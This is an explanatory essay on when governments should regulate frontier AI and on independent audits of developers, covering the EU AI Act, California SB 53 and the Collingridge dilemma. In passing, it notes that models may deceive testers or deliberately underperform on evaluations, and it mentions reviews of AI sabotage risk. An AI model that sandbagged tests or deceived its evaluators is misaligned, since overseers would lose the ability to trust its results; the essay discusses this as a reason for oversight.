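# When Governments Should Act on AI, and the Case for Independent Oversight of AI Developers

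## Who checks AI developers today

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. For the most part, each developer judges for itself whether its model is safe enough to release.

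Policymakers have to decide when to act on this arrangement. If they legislate early, they may understand the technology poorly, but if they wait, the law may come after the harm it should have prevented. They also have to decide whether independent outside examiners with deep access to a developer can do what an early law cannot.

Definitions of "frontier" AI differ. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large" one with heavier duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,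 2026) defines a frontier system as one that performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Brundage and colleagues prefer this definition because a model's danger depends on what it can do, which is only loosely related to what it cost to train. The drawback is that nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, whereas a company can estimate the number of operations before training starts.

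### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone with an account can probe a released model, and people find real faults that way. But they can't check much of what makes a developer safe or unsafe. The newest models may not be out yet, or the company may offer them only to selected customers, with fewer guardrails. Users also can't tell how hard it would be to steal a model's weights from the company's servers. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and in effect they are the model. Users can't find out how the company trained the model either, so they don't know, for example, whether the training data included the test questions, which would make a good score mean very little.

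Developers also use their own models inside the company, including models they have not released, a practice called internal deployment. A model working on the company's code and research can do damage there even if no customer uses it. California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the public report that a new release does. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will not see them.

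Some of the secrecy is justified. Developers withhold details of how they expect an attacker to make a biological or chemical weapon, because those details would help the attacker. Brundage and colleagues expect tests of public products to reveal less over time. Systems made of several interacting models are harder to understand from their final output, and a model may come to give deceptive answers or perform below its real ability during a test. If this prediction is right, the case for looking at non-public evidence gets stronger as models improve.

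### Evaluation, verification and audit

Writers on AI policy use these words loosely, but an example helps to separate them. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester might ask specialists which steps in making such a weapon defeat most novices, write laboratory questions about those steps, put them to the model and score the answers. The score is evidence about the claim but doesn't settle it. A low score may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly, and no finite set of questions can prove that a model cannot do something. A high score is also inconclusive if the questions reward textbook knowledge of biology. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, surveys the field in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026)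 and describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim made by a developer is true. The examiner starts with the sentence about novices and the company's evidence for it. The best account of this process is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. An examiner can rerun the company's tests with the same prompts and scoring rules on a nearly identical version of the model. Reruns often reveal errors in the original testing, or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. The examiner can also check whether the test measures skill at making weapons or just general knowledge of microbiology, and look for unstated assumptions in the company's argument from the scores to the word "cannot".

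An audit is broader. It examines a developer's systems and practices against a stated standard, such as a regulation, industry practice or the company's own published safety policy, and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. The claim about novices is one of many items an auditor checks. Others include whether the company ran the tests it promised in its policy, and ran them before release; whether a product manager could overrule the safety team; whether employees use a version without the safeguards; and whether a thief could steal the weights and remove the safeguards. A company whose claim is true can still fail an audit if its testing was too careless to show that the model is harmless.

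Audits also differ in depth, and Brundage and colleagues grade the confidence that each can justify on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

The distinction between evaluations and audits has caused confusion in practice. METR, probably the best-known outside evaluator, had to publish a post in 2024, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, to explain that it had run evaluations and never meant to claim that it had audited anything. Less than two years later, Brundage and colleagues counted one of METR's newer projects, a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. But they also wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist.

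### The examiners

A developer's own safety team is the first to check its models. According to the Forum, internal staff test whether a new model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to proceed. These staff know the systems better than any outsider, but they work for a company that wants to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early.

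Outside the companies, research organisations do much of the checking. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations pay for most of its work, and it takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access that they supply. Apollo Research specialises in studying whether models deceive the people who run and test them. In 2026 some outside researchers also began working inside a developer as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's.

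The UK government tests leading AI models before and after release through its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the results of two years of testing, which covered cyber security and the help that models can give in biology and chemistry, among other areas.

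The American body is smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. Its official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). As of that November report, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A month earlier,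 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials closer to the president's staff.

Commercial auditors, such as the firms that audit company accounts or certify battery safety, so far do little checking of AI developers. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits but does not carry them out. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brundage thinks existing accounting, assurance and testing firms, or startups, could do the work. Staffing would be hard because few people have both the technical and governance skills needed, and the companies under audit can usually pay them more.

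### What developers publish, and on whose terms

Most of what the public learns about this testing comes from two kinds of document, both written by developers. A system card accompanies a new model and describes what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what safeguards the company has added. In California, a developer can use the card to meet its legal duty to publish a transparency report. In that report, a large developer must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. Brundage and colleagues looked at system cards in late 2025 and found that they covered outside evaluation inconsistently. Some cards mentioned evaluators only in general terms, and methods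 were often missing. Some developers had used outside evaluators but did not name them.

In a risk report, a developer sets out how serious it believes a danger from its models to be, and on what evidence. Unlike a pre-release evaluation, the report can cover a danger that isn't specific to one release. METR has done both kinds of review. In June and September 2026, it published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also reviewed sections of the Risk Reports that Anthropic dated February and August 2026, including one on the risks of handing AI research over to AI and another on models that pursue unintended ends in high-stakes settings. These reviews started from a written argument rather than a model to test, and checking such an argument properly requires information about the company that prompting a model can't reveal.

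Developers have mostly chosen who evaluates them and on what conditions. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation in outside evaluation was voluntary and only a few developers did much of it. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. Those who got more access worked under confidential contracts drawn up case by case, and the developer could influence when they tested, what they looked at and what they published. They usually saw a model only once, although companies keep changing models after release. Evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill to be allowed back.

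The developers' own description is similar. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members as engaging outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is a sensible way to get useful results, but the company decides which times and depths qualify, which is less reassuring to anyone who suspects it might prefer to avoid certain results. Brundage told Kahn more bluntly that the companies "kind of write their own rules".

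Government testing has done little to change this. NIST says companies work with the American center "on a voluntary basis". The White House completed a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not released the text.

Lawmakers have pushed a little harder for outside checks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, calls on developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. An earlier draft of California's Senate Bill 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement in response to the bill's opponents, according to a California Assembly committee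 analysis, and in the same round of changes raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The law that passed requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and a company that used none can comply by saying so.

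## The timing problem: rules made too early and rules made too late

The audits that legislators cut from California's Senate Bill 53 would not have begun until 2030. Keeping them would have required legislators to describe in 2025 what an auditor should check five years later, in models that nobody had built, but cutting them risked leaving the state without required audits when it needs them. For more than forty years, scholars of technology have argued over whether to regulate early or late, mostly in the context of cars, chemicals and power stations.

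### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought they can seldom do both at once. When a technology is new, they can change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. They learn about the harm once the technology is in wide use, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

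He illustrated this with the car, an example that Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was still easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. A British Royal Commission had studied the dangers of the car two years earlier, and its chief worry, according to Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI*, was the dust that cars threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and governments that try to reduce them meet economic and political resistance.

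A mature technology is hard to change partly because other technologies have come to depend on it and would have to change too. People who make their living from it also defend it. Something similar is happening with AI as businesses build products on particular models and investors pay for data centres whose use they expect to sell.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews forty years of regulation, mostly environmental, and concludes that the dilemma is real but much less disabling than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists know what comes out of the exhaust. In such cases regulators usually started late and then caught up. With nuclear power and civil aviation they knew less, because rare accidents in complicated systems are hard to predict. But they had more control, because a fairly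 small number of competent organisations ran the equipment and almost nobody opposed strict safety rules. In the 1970s, biologists even stopped some of the first recombinant DNA experiments while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

Parson puts AI among the hard cases. The term covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" can easily restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones, and much of the harm depends on what people decide to do with the technology. A law limited to frontier developers avoids some of this difficulty because it applies to a few technically competent companies that a regulator can find, much as in aviation. But a thief can obtain a model by copying its weights, which isn't possible with an airliner.

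Parson also attaches a condition to the success stories. Regulators can safely catch up later only if the damage builds gradually and nature can absorb it in the meantime. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether that condition holds.

### Collingridge's own remedy

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, finds that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work. He thought it was hopeless to try to forecast a new technology's effects well enough to act on the forecast. He recommended instead making decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake costs little while it lasts.

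Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, preferring small units to large ones, and avoiding heavy fixed costs that can't be recovered if the choice proves wrong. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, which took a long time to build, came in large units, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI shares several of these features. By Collingridge's test, publishing a model's weights is about the least correctable decision a developer can make, because nobody can recall the copies.

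The same test applies to laws. A legislature can give a rule an expiry date, or let a regulator move a threshold without a new statute. Parson recommends a similar approach for powerful new technologies, in which governments adopt controls before the evidence is complete but design them so that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. He admits that this would move some power from elected legislatures to technical bodies, and that regulated companies would need a way to appeal.

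Collingridge also cared about who monitors a technology. He thought the experts large organisations hire tend to be too optimistic about it, and that dogma flourishes where scrutiny is light or the people doing it can't form an independent view. He wanted monitoring to continue for as long as debate was possible, instead of ending with a single approval.

Croy makes the good objection that flexibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much of it to buy. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, or of making a mistake about it, so advice to choose the most correctable path would have been useless to a car maker. If prediction really is impossible, nobody can estimate what flexibility is worth. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees, and that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.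 This seems right for AI, where people can forecast some dangers much better than others. The objection is also weaker for laws than for machines, because adding an expiry date to a law costs far less than redesigning an engine.

### The pacing problem

People often confuse the Collingridge dilemma with the pacing problem, which is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast law can follow. The term "pacing problem" comes from an Arizona State University project that produced the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In its introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules for information technology. Drafters describe current practices, companies change those practices, and soon the wording no longer covers what the companies do.

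Faster procedures help only with the pacing problem, while research and testing help mainly with Collingridge's. A legislature that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in the early years it still would not know which law to pass. One with perfect foresight might still act too late if it needed two years to pass anything.

AI makes both problems worse. When models change every few months, lawmakers have less time between learning that something is dangerous and seeing it in general use. Legislating early does not remove the pacing problem, because a law starts to become outdated as soon as it passes.

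### Too early, too late, or both

A rule comes too early if it does damage because lawmakers didn't yet know enough to write it well. It may target the wrong thing, lock in a poor standard or burden harmless work.

AI rules are at particular risk of picking the wrong targets because so much depends on how developers build models at the time. Leicht's *A Moving Target* gives the example of computing power shifting from a model's initial training to inference, which means running the model to produce answers. A law that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used in training could then miss some of them. Clumsy bans on cloning had a similar problem, and Parson notes that researchers easily worked around them. Early rules can also drive work elsewhere. Chesterman writes that American stem cell researchers fell behind their foreign competitors after the United States limited such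 research in 2001.

A rule comes too late if the harm has already happened, or if the industry has grown so large and useful that lawmakers can no longer change it. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* reports that experts who want California to regulate AI point to tobacco and social media, which governments regretted not regulating sooner.

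The European Union made both mistakes in its AI Act. It chose the law's basic concept, the AI system, too early and turned to general-purpose models too late. The Act originally covered only systems with a specific intended purpose, and legislators added a section on general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, the new section relies on the Act's definition of a "serious incident," but legislators left that definition as it was, written for systems.

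### The argument for waiting

Dean Ball has made the fullest case for waiting. He writes a newsletter on AI policy and was the main staff author of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, so he now has a financial interest in the question, though he made most of the argument before that. Ball objects to making large, ambitious rules now, but he doesn't think AI is harmless or overrated. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 percent or more, and he said that developers have some responsibility to reduce well-understood risks of misuse. His argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

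The first argument against making rules early is that we know too little. Ball says that nobody can yet tell whether AI companies will end up more like utilities or Standard Oil. He isn't sure whether models with openly available weights will prevent a dangerous concentration of power or turn out to be a terrible idea, and a rule made now could settle the matter by accident. He also mentions models that keep learning after release. Regulators can treat these much like today's models if they learn through a very long working memory, but the risks are quite different if they rewrite their own weights as they work.

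Some of Ball's opponents have conceded part of this. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), probably the best-known argument for acting early, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues admit that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise to put in a law. But we know more about some dangers than others, as Ball also recognises. He approves of government work on encryption that quantum computers can't break, because mathematicians know almost for certain what such computers could do to existing codes. He thinks biosecurity and cybersecurity are partly like that. So ignorance is a much stronger reason to delay general rules for AI than to delay defences against a known threat.

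Ball also argues that rules are hard to repeal. He says that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones. The history of the training threshold supports him. Ball objected to the figure of 10^26 operations in Senate Bill 1047, the 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. He then tried and failed to keep the threshold out of its successor, Senate Bill 53, and still expects lawmakers to regret including it. Similarly, the EU's definition of a serious incident stayed in place even when legislators reopened the text. But Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, observed that AI is always changing and that a calm moment for careful legislation may never come. Lawmakers can also make a rule easier to repeal.

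The third premise is that there will be evidence of danger before the danger itself. In 2024, while SB 1047 was pending, Ball's *The Timing of AI Regulation* listed three things a person would have to believe to think that waiting was reckless: that models would leap from harmless to catastrophic, that those models would be out of anyone's control, and that policymakers would stand by for perhaps 6 to 18 months while it happened. Ball thought the first was the most believable, and that believing all three would "defy reason".

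Listing the beliefs separately makes the worry look less likely than it is. If the three beliefs were independent and each had a probability of 0.3, the probability that all three were true would be 0.027. But they aren't independent, because a sudden leap would leave developers less time to build safeguards and governments less time to notice. If the leap raised the probability of each of the others to 0.6, the combined probability would be 0.108, four times as high. A critic of Ball doesn't need to believe in a leap, because rules could also come too late if models became dangerous steadily and legislators moved even more slowly.

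Ball's own record is better evidence for the premise. Soon after legislators amended SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball, until then a sceptic, tried it and concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was within sight. He went on to support SB 53, a much less controversial bill that became law in California. He adds that no catastrophe occurred in the meantime that SB 1047 would have prevented. But one year without a catastrophe proves little about whether it was safe to wait. Even if the chance of a disaster that year had been one in ten, California would probably have avoided one.

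Some of the evidence may also be visible only inside the companies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball predicts that the most important decisions, about internal deployment and about AI that improves AI, will increasingly come before any public release. Laws that apply only on release won't cover those decisions. He also says he joined OpenAI partly because he could no longer think clearly about companies like it from the outside. If someone who follows the industry as closely as Ball does can't see enough from outside, a legislator waiting for evidence has little chance of getting it in time.

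Finally, Ball argues that governments will have time to act and will use it. In 2024 he pointed out that when the pandemic came, the American government took radical control of the economy and daily life within weeks. He noted that under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, the government could seize a developer's computers, intellectual property and office furniture.

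Later events have cast doubt on this premise. As of October 2025, Washington had "largely declined to act" on frontier AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Ball complained in the June 2026 interview that officials had then imposed global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. He attributed the government's reaction to Fable, an Anthropic model that users lost access to soon after its release, to a mixture of real security concerns, politics and a lack of knowledge about frontier AI. He was right that a frightened government moves quickly. But he had recommended waiting because a later rule would rest on evidence and fit the actual risk, and an order issued with 90 minutes' notice is unlikely to do either.

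### The argument for acting early

In 2023, Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote that no released model yet seemed to pose severe risks to public safety. They still wanted governments to start building regulation, mainly because a dangerous ability can appear quickly and is hard to take back.

Anderljung and colleagues drew their evidence that capability can jump from language models of the time. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had appeared quite suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers dispute this. They have stronger evidence that models can change after release. Users found that they could improve a model's answers by asking it to reason step by step.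 Customers can also train a model further on their own data or connect it to other software. A model can therefore become more dangerous after it has passed its tests.

Harm can also rise sharply when a model's abilities improve only gradually. Ball makes this point about cyberattacks, where the damage depends more on the value of the target than on the skill of the attacker. A slight improvement may enable a model to break into a power company and do a great deal of damage. By June 2026, Ball could say that alarming cyber abilities had arrived roughly when he expected them, which is some evidence that such developments can be predicted. But predictions don't help much with timing if legislators won't act on them, and Ball himself advises legislators not to.

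The second reason for acting early is that some harm is permanent. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and very little to use, so many more people can misuse one than could have built it. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave its weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week people had posted them on several public websites. Researchers at Stanford then used LLaMA to make a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Neither model posed a danger of permanent harm, but one that did could leak in the same way, and no later law could bring the copies back. Other AI risks are easier to correct later. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and a bank can recover from many kinds of fraud. For these risks, Parson's history of regulators who started late and caught up is fairly encouraging.

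Advocates of early action also say that lawmaking is slow, and they are mostly right. Even in a state that wanted to act, a year passed between the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 and its successor. The pandemic and the export controls show that governments can issue orders much faster, but training staff and developing reliable tests take longer. Wiblin's argument is mainly about the time needed to build this capacity. If rules and institutions exist a little before anyone needs them, officials can see how they work and fix them year by year. This is close to Collingridge's remedy, and it depends on legislators revising the rules, which Ball doubts they will do.

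An early rule can still be a bad one. Anderljung and colleagues warn against overregulation as well as delay, and their proposals begin with shared safety standards and ways for regulators to find out what developers are doing. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends "targeted interventions" that balance benefits against material risks. Ball also accepts "small things" now. The two sides disagree more about how large a first step the evidence can justify than about whether to do anything.

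### A worked example

Some made-up numbers help to show where they disagree. The units are arbitrary and the example is only illustrative.

Suppose a danger has a 0.2 probability of being real and would cause a loss of 100. If lawmakers never act, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. A rule adopted now causes a loss of 5 whether or not the danger is real, and prevents 80 percent of the harm. The expected harm falls from 20 to 4, so the total expected loss is 5 + 4 = 9.

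If lawmakers wait, they find out whether the danger is real and adopt a rule only if it is. The later rule also costs 5 but is better informed and prevents 90 percent of the harm. The drawback is that a real danger may do its damage before the rule arrives. Call the probability of this q. With a real danger, lawmakers then lose 100 with probability q, and otherwise lose 15, which is 5 for the rule and 10 for the harm it fails to prevent. The expected loss is

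0.2 × [100q + 15(1 − q)] = 3 + 17q.

Waiting and acting now cost the same when 3 + 17q = 9, or q ≈ 0.35. Below that it is better to wait.

Lawmakers' third option is to wait but spend 1 on readiness, for example on technical staff and on tests prepared in advance, so that they can act sooner if the danger proves real. If this halves q, the expected loss becomes 1 + 3 + 8.5q.

| Probability that harm comes first (q) | Rule now | Wait | Wait, with readiness |
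|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9.00 | 6.40 | 5.70 |
| 0.35 | 9.00 | 8.95 | 6.98 |
| 0.50 | 9.00 | 11.50 | 8.25 |
| 0.80 | 9.00 | 16.60 | 10.80 |

At q = 0.5, readiness is the best of the three options and plain waiting is the worst. Once q rises above about 0.59, adopting the rule now is best. The result also depends on how much preparation lowers q. If spending 1 lowered q only from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss from readiness would be 10.8, and adopting the rule now would again be the best option.

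People disagree about almost every number here. Wiblin thinks that whether someone finds loss of control over AI plausible is probably the best single predictor of their views on AI governance, and in the example that belief affects both the probability of danger and the size of the loss. If q is 0.5, waiting is better than making a rule now only when the probability of danger is below about 0.13. A larger possible loss also favours acting now. If the loss would be 1,000 instead of 100, the value of q at which the two choices break even falls from 0.35 to about 0.13.

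Ball would probably object most to the cost of the early rule. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Ball argues that developers earn their best margins in the few months after a model's release, so every week of delay hurts them. If the early rule cost 10 instead of 5, waiting would be the better choice up to q = 0.65. The worry is plausible for a rule that delays releases, but much less so for one that only requires a company to publish its safety policy. Ball also fears that a bad rule might shape the industry for decades, which the example doesn't account for. This would help explain why he wouldn't base public policy on a view of the future that he held with only 60 or 70 percent confidence, although in the example a probability of 0.2 can be enough.

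The early rule might also be worse than the example assumes. If lawmakers understood the danger so poorly that their rule prevented only half the harm, its expected loss would be 15, and they should wait unless q were above 0.7. But the example also treats the early rule as permanent. Suppose lawmakers could repeal it once they learned that the danger wasn't real, and that repeal saved half its cost. The expected cost of the rule would fall from 5 to 3 and the total from 9 to 7, which at q = 0.5 is better than readiness. So it matters a lot whether Ball is right that rules are hard to repeal.

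Collingridge would have rejected the whole calculation. He held that people decide about new technologies in ignorance, without any probabilities to multiply, and should therefore judge an option by how easily they can correct it. He has a point about some of these inputs. Nobody has a good estimate of q, which depends on how soon dangerous abilities appear, how soon anyone outside the company finds out, and how long lawmakers then take to respond. Governments have little influence over the first, but they can affect the other two.

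## What the first AI laws show about timing

Since 2021 the European Union, China, California and New York have all drafted AI laws and then had to rework them, in some cases before they took effect. The revisions give some evidence of what a government loses by legislating early or by waiting. But there are only a few cases, and some of the changes had little to do with the technology.

### The EU AI Act

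The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and left most others alone. Sorting by use works for software with one job but not for a general-purpose model, so the member states and the European Parliament added a chapter on such models during the negotiations, according to the Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

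The chapter that legislators added late has stayed on schedule, but the original high-risk rules have been delayed. Companies needed detailed technical standards to know how to meet the high-risk duties, and in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Many national governments were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

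In July 2026 European Union legislators postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of those duties would have started.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
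| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

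The postponement is weak evidence that Europe legislated before it understood AI. Hiring software did not change so much between 2024 and 2026 that the rules stopped making sense. The drafters set dates without knowing when the standards would be ready, a mistake they could also have made with rules for lifts or toys. The law scholar Raposo (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment delayed those demands without fixing them. If so, companies will face the same excessive duties in December 2027.

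The general-purpose chapter avoided the wait for standards because it relies on a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, with comments from companies and others, and finished in July 2025, about two months late. The code's safety chapter applies to developers of models with "systemic risk". Each developer writes its own framework for assessing and reducing the risks and then has to follow it. Under one commitment, developers must assign four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) to staff they choose, and describe the assignment in the framework.

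Wording this general can still apply after the technology changes, but companies may not know what it requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a whole report on how to interpret that one commitment, with a detailed checklist. The code also gives companies less legal protection than a standard would, because the law presumes that a developer who meets an official standard has complied, but not one who only follows the code.

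### China's generative AI measures

China's regulators finished a rule on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule dealt mainly with deepfakes, although it also covered generated text. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. The final version came out that July and took effect on 15 August.

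The regulator softened the draft considerably in those three months. The draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final text instead requires providers to take effective measures to make their services more accurate and reliable. It also dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and it exempted organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. The agencies called the measures "interim" and have since dealt with other problems in separate rules, including one on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025.

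China had adopted binding rules on chatbots before the EU agreed on the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI. The early draft of China's rules did little damage because the agency consulted on it and could rewrite it without a legislative vote. But the same freedom lets Chinese agencies impose controls that nobody can challenge effectively, and the rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". Other countries could copy the narrow scope and interim status of the rules without the censorship.

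### California and New York

When California legislators introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, the best models were roughly of GPT-4's generation, and most of the progress had come from larger training runs. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so this threshold alone would eventually cover ordinary models, and legislators added a second condition that training cost at least $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that the final text would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers whose failure to meet these duties caused such harm.

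Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini earlier that month. O1-mini was much smaller than the leading models but beat many of them at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

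Senate Bill 53 became law a year later and took effect in January 2026. It replaced the duty of reasonable care with duties to disclose. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, update it at least once a year and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a new kind of model doesn't make these duties obsolete.

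But SB 53's compute threshold is harder to update than that of SB 1047, the bill it replaced. The legislature kept the threshold at 10^26 operations even though it knew about o1. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the number itself from 2027. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them.

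New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. By waiting, New York got a law that companies can follow alongside California's, but it also copied California's threshold.

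### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The model uses about two of these to make a prediction, and the training software uses about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

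C ≈ 6ND.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on that much text would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations. This is just under the 10^25 threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 with the same text, a developer would need a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

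There were good reasons to choose this measure in 2023. Models improved fairly predictably as developers added computing power and data. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so governments can notice them fairly easily. A run at the EU threshold cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Only a few rich companies could afford that, so the threshold spared small ones. Developers could also tell before training whether the law would apply.

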